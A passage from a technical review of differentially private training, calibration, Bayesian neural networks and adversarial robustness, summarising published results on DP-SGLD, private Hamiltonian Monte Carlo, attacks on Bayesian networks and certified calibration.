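Another approach is to use a network with fewer weights, which reduces the total noise. In *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) built networks that reuse each filter in several rotated and mirrored positions instead of learning a separate filter for each. These networks beat the previous best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 by 9.2%. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, was on average 17% lower than a conventional network's. The paper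 presents this as better calibration, but greater accuracy also lowers the Brier score, so we can't tell from the 17% how much calibration improved. For example, on a yes-or-no task, a perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.16 if it always gives its answer a probability of 80%, and 0.09 if it always gives 90%.

Overconfidence remains a problem for newer private training methods. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) compares several on MNIST, including some that adapt during training. All had a higher ECE than non-private training, especially at strict privacy levels.

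### Language models that write text

Private training seems to have the opposite effect on models that generate text. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. When trained with differential privacy, the model spread its probability over more possible next words, and more so at stricter privacy levels.

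It also made more false statements. The team asked for articles on recent AI topics that GPT-J couldn't have seen in pre-training, split each article into claims, and used another language model to check them against Wikipedia. On average, 37.7% of the claims were supported after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave no measurable benefit on these topics. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in articles from the ε = 16 model than in those from the ordinary fine-tuned model.

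These results are consistent with the ones for classifiers. An MNLI classifier is trained on many examples of each of its three labels, so it can learn which label to choose even from clipped gradients. A fact about a new product may appear in only a few articles, and differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one of them. In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without privacy, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn even facts repeated that often.

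Lowering the temperature makes the private model's word choices less spread out but doesn't change the words' order of probability. On material from GPT-J's original pre-training data, private fine-tuning preserved this order and hardly affected the share of false claims. On the new articles, it changed the order, so a lower temperature could make the model more likely to choose a wrong word.

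## Private Bayesian networks and the price of each posterior sample

Temperature scaling can correct a network's average confidence, but it can't help a doctor find the X-rays that the network is likely to get wrong. A Bayesian neural network might, because plausible settings of its weights tend to give different predictions for images unlike the training data. Bayesian methods also seem to suit private training, because differential privacy requires randomness and drawing weights from a posterior is already random. A draw might therefore protect each patient's data without added noise, an idea researchers call "privacy for free".

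### What one draw costs

Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, calculated how much privacy a single draw from the posterior provides. This depends on how much one record can change the likelihood. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average age of its patients. Ages run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the prior is weak. With 10,000 patients, their formula gives one draw an ε of about 0.24 at δ = 0.00001, if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one patient. More patients or a more informative prior would lower ε.

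More data doesn't always strengthen the privacy guarantee. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, the bound for adding or removing a patient gives an ε of about 5.3, however many patients there are. With a prior variance of 100, it rises to about 98. The likelihood can be almost flat in logistic regression, so only the prior is certain to limit how far one patient can shift the posterior. In a deep network, there is no fixed limit on how much one patient's record can change the likelihood, so a posterior sample has no automatic privacy guarantee.

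A single draw is also only one network with fixed weights. The hospital can make any number of predictions with it without further privacy loss, but those predictions don't show how much plausible networks disagree. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* raises this objection to the whole approach. Seeing that disagreement takes many draws, each of which uses the private data again. In the example with patients' ages, 100 draws raise ε from 0.24 to about 2.5.

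If the true posterior isn't private, a private sampler has to be inaccurate. Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the error in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*. For example, if the posterior violates the DP inequality at ε = 1 even with δ = 0.5, then any sampler that satisfies the inequality at ε = 1 with a negligible δ must, on some dataset, get the probability of some outcome wrong by more than 13 percentage points.

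### Three private Bayesian networks

In *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability*, Qiyiwen Zhang and colleagues (2021) built three Bayesian networks whose privacy guarantee comes from clipping and noise during training.

DP-SGLD is a private form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every training step so that the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling at one point. It saves the weights from many late steps and averages their predictions. DP-BBP ("Bayes by Backprop") gives every weight a mean and a standard deviation and learns both with DP-SGD. Anyone can then draw new weights from these distributions without further privacy loss, because sampling is post-processing. DP-MC Dropout trains an ordinary network with dropout and keeps dropout on at prediction time, so each prediction comes from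 a slightly different network.

The paper also shows that DP-SGLD is a special case of DP-SGD. Both clip gradients, add Gaussian noise and take a step, and the prior plays the part of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In DP-SGLD, however, the learning rate λ fixes the amount of noise. With n training images, batches of size |B| and clipping limit C, its noise is equivalent to DP-SGD noise with a standard deviation of

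|B| / (n · C · √λ)

times C. (One line of the theorem has √λ on top, which contradicts its other line and the paper's privacy formula.) For MNIST's 60,000 images, with |B| = 256, λ = 0.00001 and C = 1, this comes to 1.35. Quadrupling the learning rate would halve it and weaken the privacy guarantee. Larger batches make DP-SGLD more private, whereas in DP-SGD they weaken the guarantee at a given noise level.

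Qiyiwen Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary private training may provide Bayesian uncertainty as a by-product. But its steps match those of a Bayesian sampler at only one noise level. Even then, the weights may not follow the true posterior, because clipping changes the gradients.

They tested the methods on MNIST at ε just under 1. These are the results for a network with two layers:

| Method | Private accuracy | Non-private accuracy | Private ECE, Gaussian prior | Private ECE, no prior |
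|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGLD | 90% | 95% | 0.007 | 0.126 |
| DP-BBP | 80% | 97% | 0.204 | 0.167 |
| DP-MC Dropout | 78% | 98% | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| DP-SGD, not Bayesian | 77% | 97% | 0.013 | 0.106 |

We can conclude little about Bayesian methods from DP-SGLD's 13-point lead over DP-SGD. Since DP-SGLD is a kind of DP-SGD, the lead must come from the choice of settings, the prior or the averaging of predictions. The lead also disappeared on a convolutional network, where both methods had 95% accuracy.

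The prior mattered more for calibration than the choice between DP-SGLD and DP-SGD. With weight decay, DP-SGD had an ECE of 0.013, close to DP-SGLD's 0.007, and without weight decay DP-SGD was better calibrated than DP-SGLD. Even when ECE is low, individual confidence bins can have large errors. On the convolutional network, DP-SGLD with a prior had an ECE of 0.003, but confidence and accuracy differed by 77.5 points in its worst bin. DP-SGLD's good results on MNIST also didn't carry over to the seven harder tasks in the clipping study.

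The three methods also differ in how much memory and time they need. DP-SGLD has to store hundreds of copies of the weights, which is impractical for very large networks. DP-BBP took 480 seconds per pass through the data, compared with about 10 for the other two.

### Privacy noise and posterior spread

The noise that privacy requires and the spread of the posterior have different causes. The noise has to hide the largest effect one person could have. The posterior's spread shows how much the data leave undecided. Suppose the hospital publishes its patients' average age at ε = 0.1, using Laplace noise, a standard choice when δ = 0:

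| Patients | Standard deviation of posterior | Standard deviation of privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 0.2 years | 0.14 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 years | 0.0014 years |

The two are equal only at about 5,000 patients. With 100 patients, an analyst who treats the published average as exact would report an uncertainty of 2 years when the actual uncertainty is about 14.

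A noise-aware posterior accounts for both. If z is the private output, it is

p(w | z) ∝ p(w) · ∫ p(z | D) · p(D | w) dD.

The integral runs over every dataset D that could have produced z. It can be written down because the noise distribution is public, but it is usually far too hard to compute, so earlier methods covered only simple models or small problems.

*Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference* (Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) avoids the integral. It first fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior with DP-SGD. It then uses all the noisy gradients from training to estimate the Gaussian's best parameters, whereas the usual private method treats the final, noisy parameters as the best ones. Near the optimum, the true gradient is roughly a straight line that crosses zero at the optimum. Each noisy gradient is a measurement of that line, so a Bayesian regression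 can estimate where it crosses zero and how uncertain that estimate is. The method then averages the fitted Gaussians over the possible optima. DP-SGD's guarantee already covers the noisy gradients, so the steps after training are post-processing and leave ε unchanged.

On a linear regression with ten input variables and 5,000 records, they checked how often regions meant to contain the true parameters with a given probability did so. At ε = 1, the typical calibration error was 0.027, compared with 0.360 for the usual method. They also fitted a logistic regression to Adult, a public dataset for predicting income from census records. At ε = 1, its typical calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.054 for the usual method.

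These tests used simple models, not neural networks. The derivation assumes that clipping never changes a gradient, though the method can still work even when it does, if the linear approximation holds. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate. Alrawajfeh and colleagues didn't count the privacy loss from choosing their settings.

Work from 2026 tries to incur the privacy loss once and then draw as many samples as needed. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* does this for a Gaussian mean with a Gaussian prior. The posterior's spread is then known in advance, so only its centre has to be estimated privately. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, with 100 unknown means, 100,000 records, ε = 1 and a prior about as informative as the data, the paper's efficient algorithm misses the centre by about a fifth of the posterior's spread. A slower algorithm misses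 it by about 3% of the spread.

Sohn and Ročková (2026), in *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking*, privately train a generator that turns random weights on the records into posterior samples. The noise added during training protects the records in all later draws, and the analyst doesn't have to specify how the data arose. *Large-Sample Bayesian Approximations for Privatized Data* (2026) starts from a published noisy summary. It draws plausible values of the confidential summary, then samples from the ordinary posterior given each value, using approximations that suit large datasets.

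### Private Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

DP-SGLD never checks whether its steps lead to the right distribution. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion and then decides whether to accept the place where it ends up. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2021), in *Differentially Private Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, made this procedure private. One round of their algorithm, DP-HMC, goes like this:

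1. Give the current weights a random momentum.
2. Compute each record's gradient, clip it, add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise.
3. Use this noisy gradient, plus the gradient of the prior, to change the momentum, and move the weights a short distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights have moved L times, with one more change of momentum at the end. The result is the proposal.
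5. For each record, compute how much the log-likelihood changes between the old weights and the proposal. Clip these changes, add them up and add Gaussian noise with variance s².
6. Let Δ be this noisy sum plus the log of the prior's ratio and the loss in kinetic energy. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, e^(Δ − s²/2)). Otherwise, count the old weights again as the next sample.

The samples follow the posterior if moves in opposite directions balance. If weights B are twice as probable as weights A, and the algorithm proposes moves between them equally often in both directions, it must be twice as likely to accept a move from A to B as one from B to A. Noise upsets this balance because it multiplies the acceptance ratio by a random factor that averages e^(s²/2) instead of 1. Subtracting s²/2 from the log of the ratio brings the average back to 1 and, for Gaussian noise, restores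 the balance exactly. Ceperley and Dewing published this correction in 1999 as part of the penalty algorithm, and Yıldırım proposed the algorithm for private data in *On the Use of Penalty MCMC for Differential Privacy* (2018).

The correction makes the algorithm reject more proposals. Without noise, it always accepts a proposal exactly as good as the current position. It accepts 62% of these with s = 1, 32% with s = 2, and 5% with s = 4.

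Clipped, noisy gradients don't change the target distribution either. They produce worse proposals, so the acceptance test rejects more. But the proof assumes that clipping in step 5 never happens. In the paper's tests, this clipping had little effect as long as it changed fewer than 20% of the values.

Every round uses the private data L + 1 times for gradients and once for the test. After k rounds, the accumulated privacy loss is

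μ = k / (2a²) + k(L + 1) / (2b²),

where a and b set the amount of noise in the test and in the gradients, relative to the most that replacing one record could change each. A larger μ means a larger ε. With 1,000 rounds and L = 10, the algorithm uses the data 12,000 times. Four such chains use it 48,000 times. To keep the same ε as for a single use, each use would need about 219 times as much noise, the square root of 48,000. Statisticians run several chains to check that they all reach the same distribution, and they discard the early part of each chain. In private HMC, the discarded samples cost as much as the others.

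Publishing only the chain's last position can reduce the privacy loss, but it leaves the hospital with only one sample again. Bertazzi and colleagues proved that for some private samplers based on Langevin dynamics, that loss stays below a fixed limit however long the chain runs, while the bound for publishing the whole chain keeps growing.

Räisä and colleagues tested DP-HMC on two artificial problems with 100,000 records each. One posterior was a 10-parameter Gaussian, and the other was a thin, curved "banana" with two parameters. They ran four chains, discarded the first half of each and compared the rest with exact samples. On the banana, DP-HMC was about as accurate as an older private sampler with an acceptance test, and much more accurate than DP-SGLD, which had trouble reaching the long tails. On the Gaussian, DP-SGLD was the most accurate.

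Sampling the whole posterior required very large values of ε. The paper's visual comparison on the banana uses ε = 15, which allows one person's data to change a probability by a factor of about 3.3 million. Räisä and colleagues conclude that private samplers can't match ordinary ones without either very loose privacy guarantees or far more than 100,000 records. Acceptance rates also fell quickly as they added parameters, so they stopped at 10. Even a small neural network has thousands of parameters, and a later section works out what HMC would require for one.

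### Bayesian networks and membership inference

Without private training, the randomness in a Bayesian network may not protect anyone. Galinkin (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, ran membership inference attacks on networks with and without dropout at prediction time. The attacker trained a substitute network to learn how a network's output probabilities differ between images it has trained on and new ones. The attack's accuracy was higher against the Bayesian version in all four comparisons:

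| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 72.1% | 77.2% |

Galinkin's explanation is that a Bayesian network is much more confident about images it has trained on than about others. Returning only the top label and its probability might help, but it would also give doctors less information. (Galinkin found no consistent difference in resistance to adversarial examples.)

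The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that a developer probably can't have both uncertainty estimates and privacy. It tested only one Bayesian method, dropout, and no network had differential privacy. The increase also ranges from less than 1 point to 11, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much of that is chance. DP-MC Dropout would limit the attack's success regardless of the network's confidence.

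### Private models that abstain

A doctor may only need the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. A common way to improve these warnings is to train an ensemble of several networks separately on the same data and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the privacy losses of the networks compose, so to keep a total budget of ε, each of M networks can have only about ε/√M. With five networks and ε = 3, each gets about 1.3 and is less accurate than a network trained with the whole budget.

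The alternative is to save copies of one network during a single DP-SGD run. For each new image, the method counts how often these checkpoints disagree with the final network's label, giving later disagreements more weight, and declines to make a prediction if the total is too high. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee covers the weights after every step, so comparing the checkpoints is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

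Rabanser and colleagues measured how many images a private network could answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private network that answers everything. These are the shares at ε = 3:

| Dataset | One network's confidence | Ensemble of five | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 80% | 75% | 84% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67% | 62% | 72% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 71% | 57% | 83% |
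| CIFAR-10 | 14% | 9% | 20% |

On all four datasets, the ensemble did worse than a single network's confidence. At ε = 1, even the checkpoint method could give answers for only 30% of the traffic signs and 4% of the CIFAR-10 images.

To measure how well each network selected images to decline, separately from its accuracy, the team compared it with a perfect abstainer of the same accuracy. A perfect abstainer with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of images without error, and if it had to answer 90%, it would be right on 89% of them. The average gap between this ideal and the checkpoint method on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.009 without privacy to 0.098 at ε = 7 and 0.152 at ε = 1.

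A small simulation suggests one reason for the poorer results. The team trained logistic regression on 1,000 points from one class and a single, distant point from another. The non-private classifier learned to separate them. The private classifiers, at ε = 7, 3 and 1, all mislabelled the distant point, with greater confidence at smaller ε. Similarly, if a hospital has only one X-ray of a rare disease, a model can learn to give its usual answer lower confidence on similar images only if that X-ray noticeably affects its training, and differential privacy limits that effect.

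## Bayesian networks trained to resist attack, and attacks on their uncertainty

A Bayesian network averages over many plausible networks, which can show a doctor where those networks disagree and might also hinder an attacker. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, under idealised conditions, attacks such as FGSM and PGD have no gradient to follow in a Bayesian network.

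### Why the gradients might cancel

The theorem concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over the posterior. This average is zero at almost every realistic image if four assumptions hold:

- The training data are unlimited, and the network is large enough to fit any function and has finished training.
- Realistic images form a smooth surface within the space of all possible images.
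- The prior is flat, so it doesn't favour one well-fitting network over another.
- The average covers the exact posterior.

Under these assumptions, every network in the posterior fits all realistic images equally well. The loss then stays the same as an image moves along the surface, so its gradient can only point off the surface. But the data contain no information about images off the surface. So every network has a counterpart that gives the same answers on realistic images but has exactly the opposite gradient. The two are equally probable, so their gradients cancel.

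Suppose the top corner of every chest X-ray is black. Two networks both give the same X-ray a pneumonia score of 4, which means 98% confidence. If the corner turned white, the first network's score would rise by 6 and the second's would fall by 6. No training image has a white corner, so the data give no reason to prefer either network, and the average of their gradients with respect to the corner is zero.

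The X-ray can still be attacked when the gradient is zero. With a white corner, the first network is almost 100% confident and the second 12%, so the average falls from 98% to 56%. If an attacker first brightens the corner slightly at random, the gradient is no longer zero and the attacker can follow it from there. Attacks that don't use gradients are unaffected. The theorem therefore describes a form of gradient masking, which also made some private networks look robust.

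Carbone and colleagues acknowledged that real networks don't meet the conditions exactly but still expected averaging to give considerable protection. Their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST seemed to confirm this.

### Errors in the early tests

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, checked the code behind those experiments and found three errors. It averaged the gradients of the separate networks, when a stronger attack uses the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code also converted scores into probabilities twice, because standard attack software does this itself and Bayesian networks usually output probabilities already. These are the accuracies on attacked MNIST images before and after correction:

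| Inference method | Attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Bayes by Backprop | PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Two other claims of robustness failed. One group had reported that dropout networks could detect adversarial examples by their uncertainty, but after Feng and colleagues fixed the code, detection was no better than chance. Another group had computed each attack on a single randomly drawn network instead of on the average. With that corrected, accuracy under PGD at r = 0.3 fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

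### Three tasks, four kinds of posterior

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. Besides HMC, dropout and Bayes by Backprop, they used function-space variational inference (FSVI), a newer method that fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. The attacks were 40 steps of PGD in the L∞ norm, at r = 0.3 on MNIST and r = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. The first task was ordinary labelling:

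| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| FSVI | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Not Bayesian | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Smaller radii didn't reveal a clear advantage for the Bayesian networks either.

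The second task was to detect attacks. Half the test images were clean and half were adversarial, and the network rejected the images it was least certain about. The score is its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores 50%. The paper puts the best and worst possible scores at 87.5% and 12.5%, but this assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The actual limits are about 85% and 15%.

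The strongest attack first changed the label and then reduced the network's uncertainty. Under this attack, the three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27% on MNIST, so they mostly rejected clean images and kept the adversarial ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, but HMC scored 60% on MNIST, which is better than random. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 41%.

The third task was to reject images of the wrong kind, such as a knee X-ray submitted to a chest X-ray model. Without an attack, networks trained on MNIST scored about 84% at rejecting images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. When the attacker altered these images to reduce uncertainty, HMC scored 47% and the others 15% to 20%. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers fell from around 80% to 15% under attack, the lowest possible score.

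These results don't refute the theorem, which assumes unlimited data. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, because running HMC on larger networks takes a supercomputer. The robustness of large networks with accurate posteriors therefore remains unknown.

### Adding the attack to the likelihood

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the likelihood so that the posterior favours networks that resist attack. Their robust likelihood, which a later experiment combined with differential privacy, is

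λ · p(y | x, w) + (1 − λ) · min p(y | x′, w),

where the minimum covers every image x′ within r of x. The first term is the ordinary likelihood, and λ, which was 0.25 in the main experiments, sets its weight. Computing the minimum exactly is too hard, so interval bound propagation (IBP) supplies a lower bound.

Suppose one network gives the correct label of an X-ray a probability of 0.9, but an attacker can reduce this to 0.2. Another gives it 0.8, and an attacker can reduce this only to 0.7. The ordinary likelihood slightly favours the first network. The robust likelihood is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375 for the first and 0.725 for the second, so this one image almost doubles the odds of the second network relative to the first.

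The change works with HMC and with several methods that need less computation. One of these, SWAG, fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that ordinary training passes through. It reached a certified accuracy of about 75% on MNIST at r = 0.1 in the L∞ norm and about 50% on CIFAR-10 at r = 1/255. The best result on Fashion-MNIST was 73% at r = 0.1. With the ordinary likelihood, certified accuracy on MNIST was zero. It was also zero when PGD replaced IBP in estimating the minimum, although those networks kept about 80% accuracy under PGD.

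To certify the averaged prediction, the method runs IBP on each sampled network, then averages the lower bounds for the correct label and the upper bounds for every other label. The certificate covers only that fixed set of networks, so a hospital that drew new ones for every X-ray would need an additional statistical argument. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023), where DP stands for dynamic programming, instead bounds the average over a whole Gaussian posterior by working backwards through the layers. On Fashion-MNIST, its certified lower bounds were on average 93% better than an earlier method's, and the computation was about 1,000 times faster.

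The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. Wicker and colleagues plotted how spread out the predicted probabilities were on familiar and unfamiliar images. On MNIST, robust training made the networks less certain about clothing images while they stayed confident about digits. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Bayesian networks were more confident about house numbers than about the kinds of photographs they had trained on, and robust training reversed this for two of three inference methods. Wicker and colleagues present this as better calibration, but they don't compare confidence with accuracy. Robust training also made the CIFAR-10 networks less certain in general, which could improve or worsen calibration.

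### What a robust posterior means

Wicker and colleagues call their robust likelihood a well-defined probability, but its values for the possible labels don't add up to one. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.8 probability of pneumonia, and an attacker can move this anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The robust likelihood is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 for "pneumonia" and 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125 for "healthy". These add up to only 0.7, so no process that assigns one of the two labels to each X-ray could match this likelihood.

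The resulting posterior usefully ranks weights by both accuracy and resistance to attack, but it no longer describes what the data imply about the weights. The usual argument that exact Bayesian predictions are calibrated on average therefore doesn't apply, and developers have to measure a robust posterior's calibration, as they would an ordinary network's.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, accept this openly. They use a Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior by e^(−loss) and allows any loss, including one that describes no data-generating process. In linear regression, the worst case has an exact formula. An attacker who can move the input x by r changes the squared error to

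(|y − ⟨w, x⟩| + r‖w‖)².

If the original error is 1, the weight vector has length 2, and r = 0.1, the squared error rises from 1 to 1.44. The robust posterior therefore favours shorter weight vectors.

On all seven datasets tested, the robust posterior had a lower loss under attack than the ordinary one, though the gains were small. The largest was a drop from 1.254 to 1.218, on a dataset about abalone. On unaltered data, the robust posterior's loss was slightly higher on five of the seven. The paper's certificates are upper bounds on the average loss on new data, which hold with a chosen probability, but they don't certify individual predictions. The bounds also depend on the length of the true weight vector, which an analyst wouldn't know, and they include a term that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

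*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) keeps a proper likelihood by modelling the attacker as a random process that turns an image x into x′. The likelihood averages over the possible attacks instead of taking the worst one. For any fixed x′, the label probabilities add up to one, so their average does too. But in the training version of this model, the label depends on the altered image, as if someone had attacked every X-ray before the radiologist labelled it. The posterior therefore has a clear meaning, but it assumes a labelling process different from the real one.

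A second version does not change training and assumes that the label depends on the original image. Given a possibly altered image, it infers which originals could have produced it and averages the predictions for those. In its simplest form, it must compare each new image with the entire training set.

They tested both versions on MNIST with changes of up to r = 2 in the L2 norm. The loss in this table is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, so lower is better:

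| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Clean loss | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Inferring the original image | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Under attack, both new defences had a higher loss than the 2.30 of a model that gives every digit a probability of 10%. They still labelled most images correctly, so they must have given the correct digit very little probability in many of their errors. The adversarial training in the comparison was also weak, because it used only one-step attacks. Neither new defence comes with certificates.

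### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker may want to change only a model's confidence, not its answers. If a hospital sends every X-ray below 0.9 confidence to a radiologist, an attacker could overload the radiologist with easy cases by lowering the confidence of correct answers, or keep mistakes from being reviewed by raising the confidence of wrong ones. Neither attack would affect the model's accuracy, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice.

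*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table gives the ECE, calculated with an equal number of predictions in each bin. The attacks had size r = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, and none changed a label.

| Network | No attack | Lower all confidence | Raise all confidence | Lower the true label's probability |
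|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.235 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

The attack in the last column requires the true label. It makes the network less confident when it is right and tends to make it more confident when it is wrong.

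Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage on ImageNet, but it worsened calibration on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE before any attack than the ordinary one had under the worst attack. Raising the confidence of the adversarially trained networks improved their calibration, which means they had been underconfident. This is probably because training matched their confidence to their accuracy on altered images, which is lower than their accuracy on clean ones.

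*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports the same tendency in 23 adversarially trained models and finds that it helps them withstand attacks that raise confidence. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares 71 robust networks with ordinary counterparts and also finds the robust ones less confident, but describes them as better calibrated when the images differ slightly from the training data. Both results can hold because lower confidence improves calibration in an overconfident network and worsens it in a well-calibrated one. Temperature scaling could raise a robust network's confidence on clean images, but it might also weaken the network's protection against attacks that raise confidence.

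Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks' confidence also tends to be less reliable on images that are easy to attack. They trained networks to be less certain about those images, which improved calibration even on data that differed from the training data. This training doesn't stop deliberate attacks on confidence. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four kinds, including some that query the model without access to its weights, and found that both existing defences and new ones designed against these attacks had significant limitations.

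### Certifying calibration

Emde and colleagues build on randomized smoothing to protect the confidence as well as the label. Smoothing can also bound the average probability that a network gives its chosen label over noisy copies of an image. For each prediction, this gives a range of confidences that an attacker could produce within r.

The Brier score has a simple worst case, in which every correct answer gets the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer gets the highest. Suppose a correct answer has confidence 0.8 and a range of 0.6 to 0.9, while a wrong answer has confidence 0.7 and a range of 0.5 to 0.85. The Brier score for the two, counting only the chosen label, is (0.2² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.265, and an attacker can raise it to at most (0.4² + 0.85²)/2 = 0.441.

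The ECE is harder to bound, because an attacker can move predictions between bins, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and search for the arrangement of predictions that gives the highest ECE. The search may miss that arrangement, so the result isn't a proven upper limit, and they call it an approximate certificate.

They also fine-tuned networks on images altered to damage calibration. Among CIFAR-10 networks close to the best certified accuracy, the lowest approximate worst-case ECE fell from 0.493 to 0.413 at r = 0.5 in the L2 norm, and from 0.564 to 0.471 at r = 1. At r = 0.05 it fell only from 0.109 to 0.100, and on ImageNet the improvement was marginal. These figures cover only predictions whose labels the method could certify, and at r = 1 the certified accuracy was 35% to 38%.

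*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to medical images, with a method that works on any trained network with usable gradients. Its bound for each confidence bin is the sum of the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images, an allowance for the limited number of images, and the largest change in confidence that an attack of size r should cause. In tests on 11 tasks at r = 0.1 in the L2 norm, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins on eight tasks under five kinds of noise and attack. On the other three, where the test images differed from those used to compute the bounds, it held for as few as 23% of bins with one network design.

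These bounds aren't guaranteed to hold, because the method estimates the largest change in confidence from the gradient at the original image. In the example of the white corner, that gradient is zero, but the confidence can fall by 42 points. The allowance for sample size covers chance differences in accuracy, but not answers that become wrong because of an attack. The bounds are also loose. With two of the three vision transformers, they differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average on the eight tasks. If a hospital's model reported 0.95 confidence, a bound of 0.4 on the calibration error would allow an accuracy as low as 55%.

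## One experiment that attempted all three

*Robustness-Privacy Trade-Off In Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ghitu, 2024) is the most direct attempt so far to train one network for privacy, robustness and calibrated uncertainty. It combines the private version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) developed by Räisä and colleagues with the robust version developed by Wicker and colleagues, and measures the accuracy, robustness, uncertainty and privacy of the resulting networks. The work is a student thesis at Imperial College London, supervised by Wicker, and it tests only small networks on images of 28 × 28 pixels. According to the thesis's own privacy calculation, the networks have no meaningful differential privacy guarantee, although the abstract claims success on all three properties.

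### The combined sampler

The algorithm keeps the moves and the noisy acceptance test of DP-HMC, the private sampler, but computes each gradient differently:

1. Draw a batch of training images and use interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the network's worst output for each one within a radius r.
2. Compute the loss on the original images and on the worst-case outputs, and mix the two with weights α and 1 − α.
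3. Average the gradient of this mixture over the batch, clip the average to length C and add Gaussian noise.

Three independent chains run this way, and the final model averages the predictions of the networks they collect.

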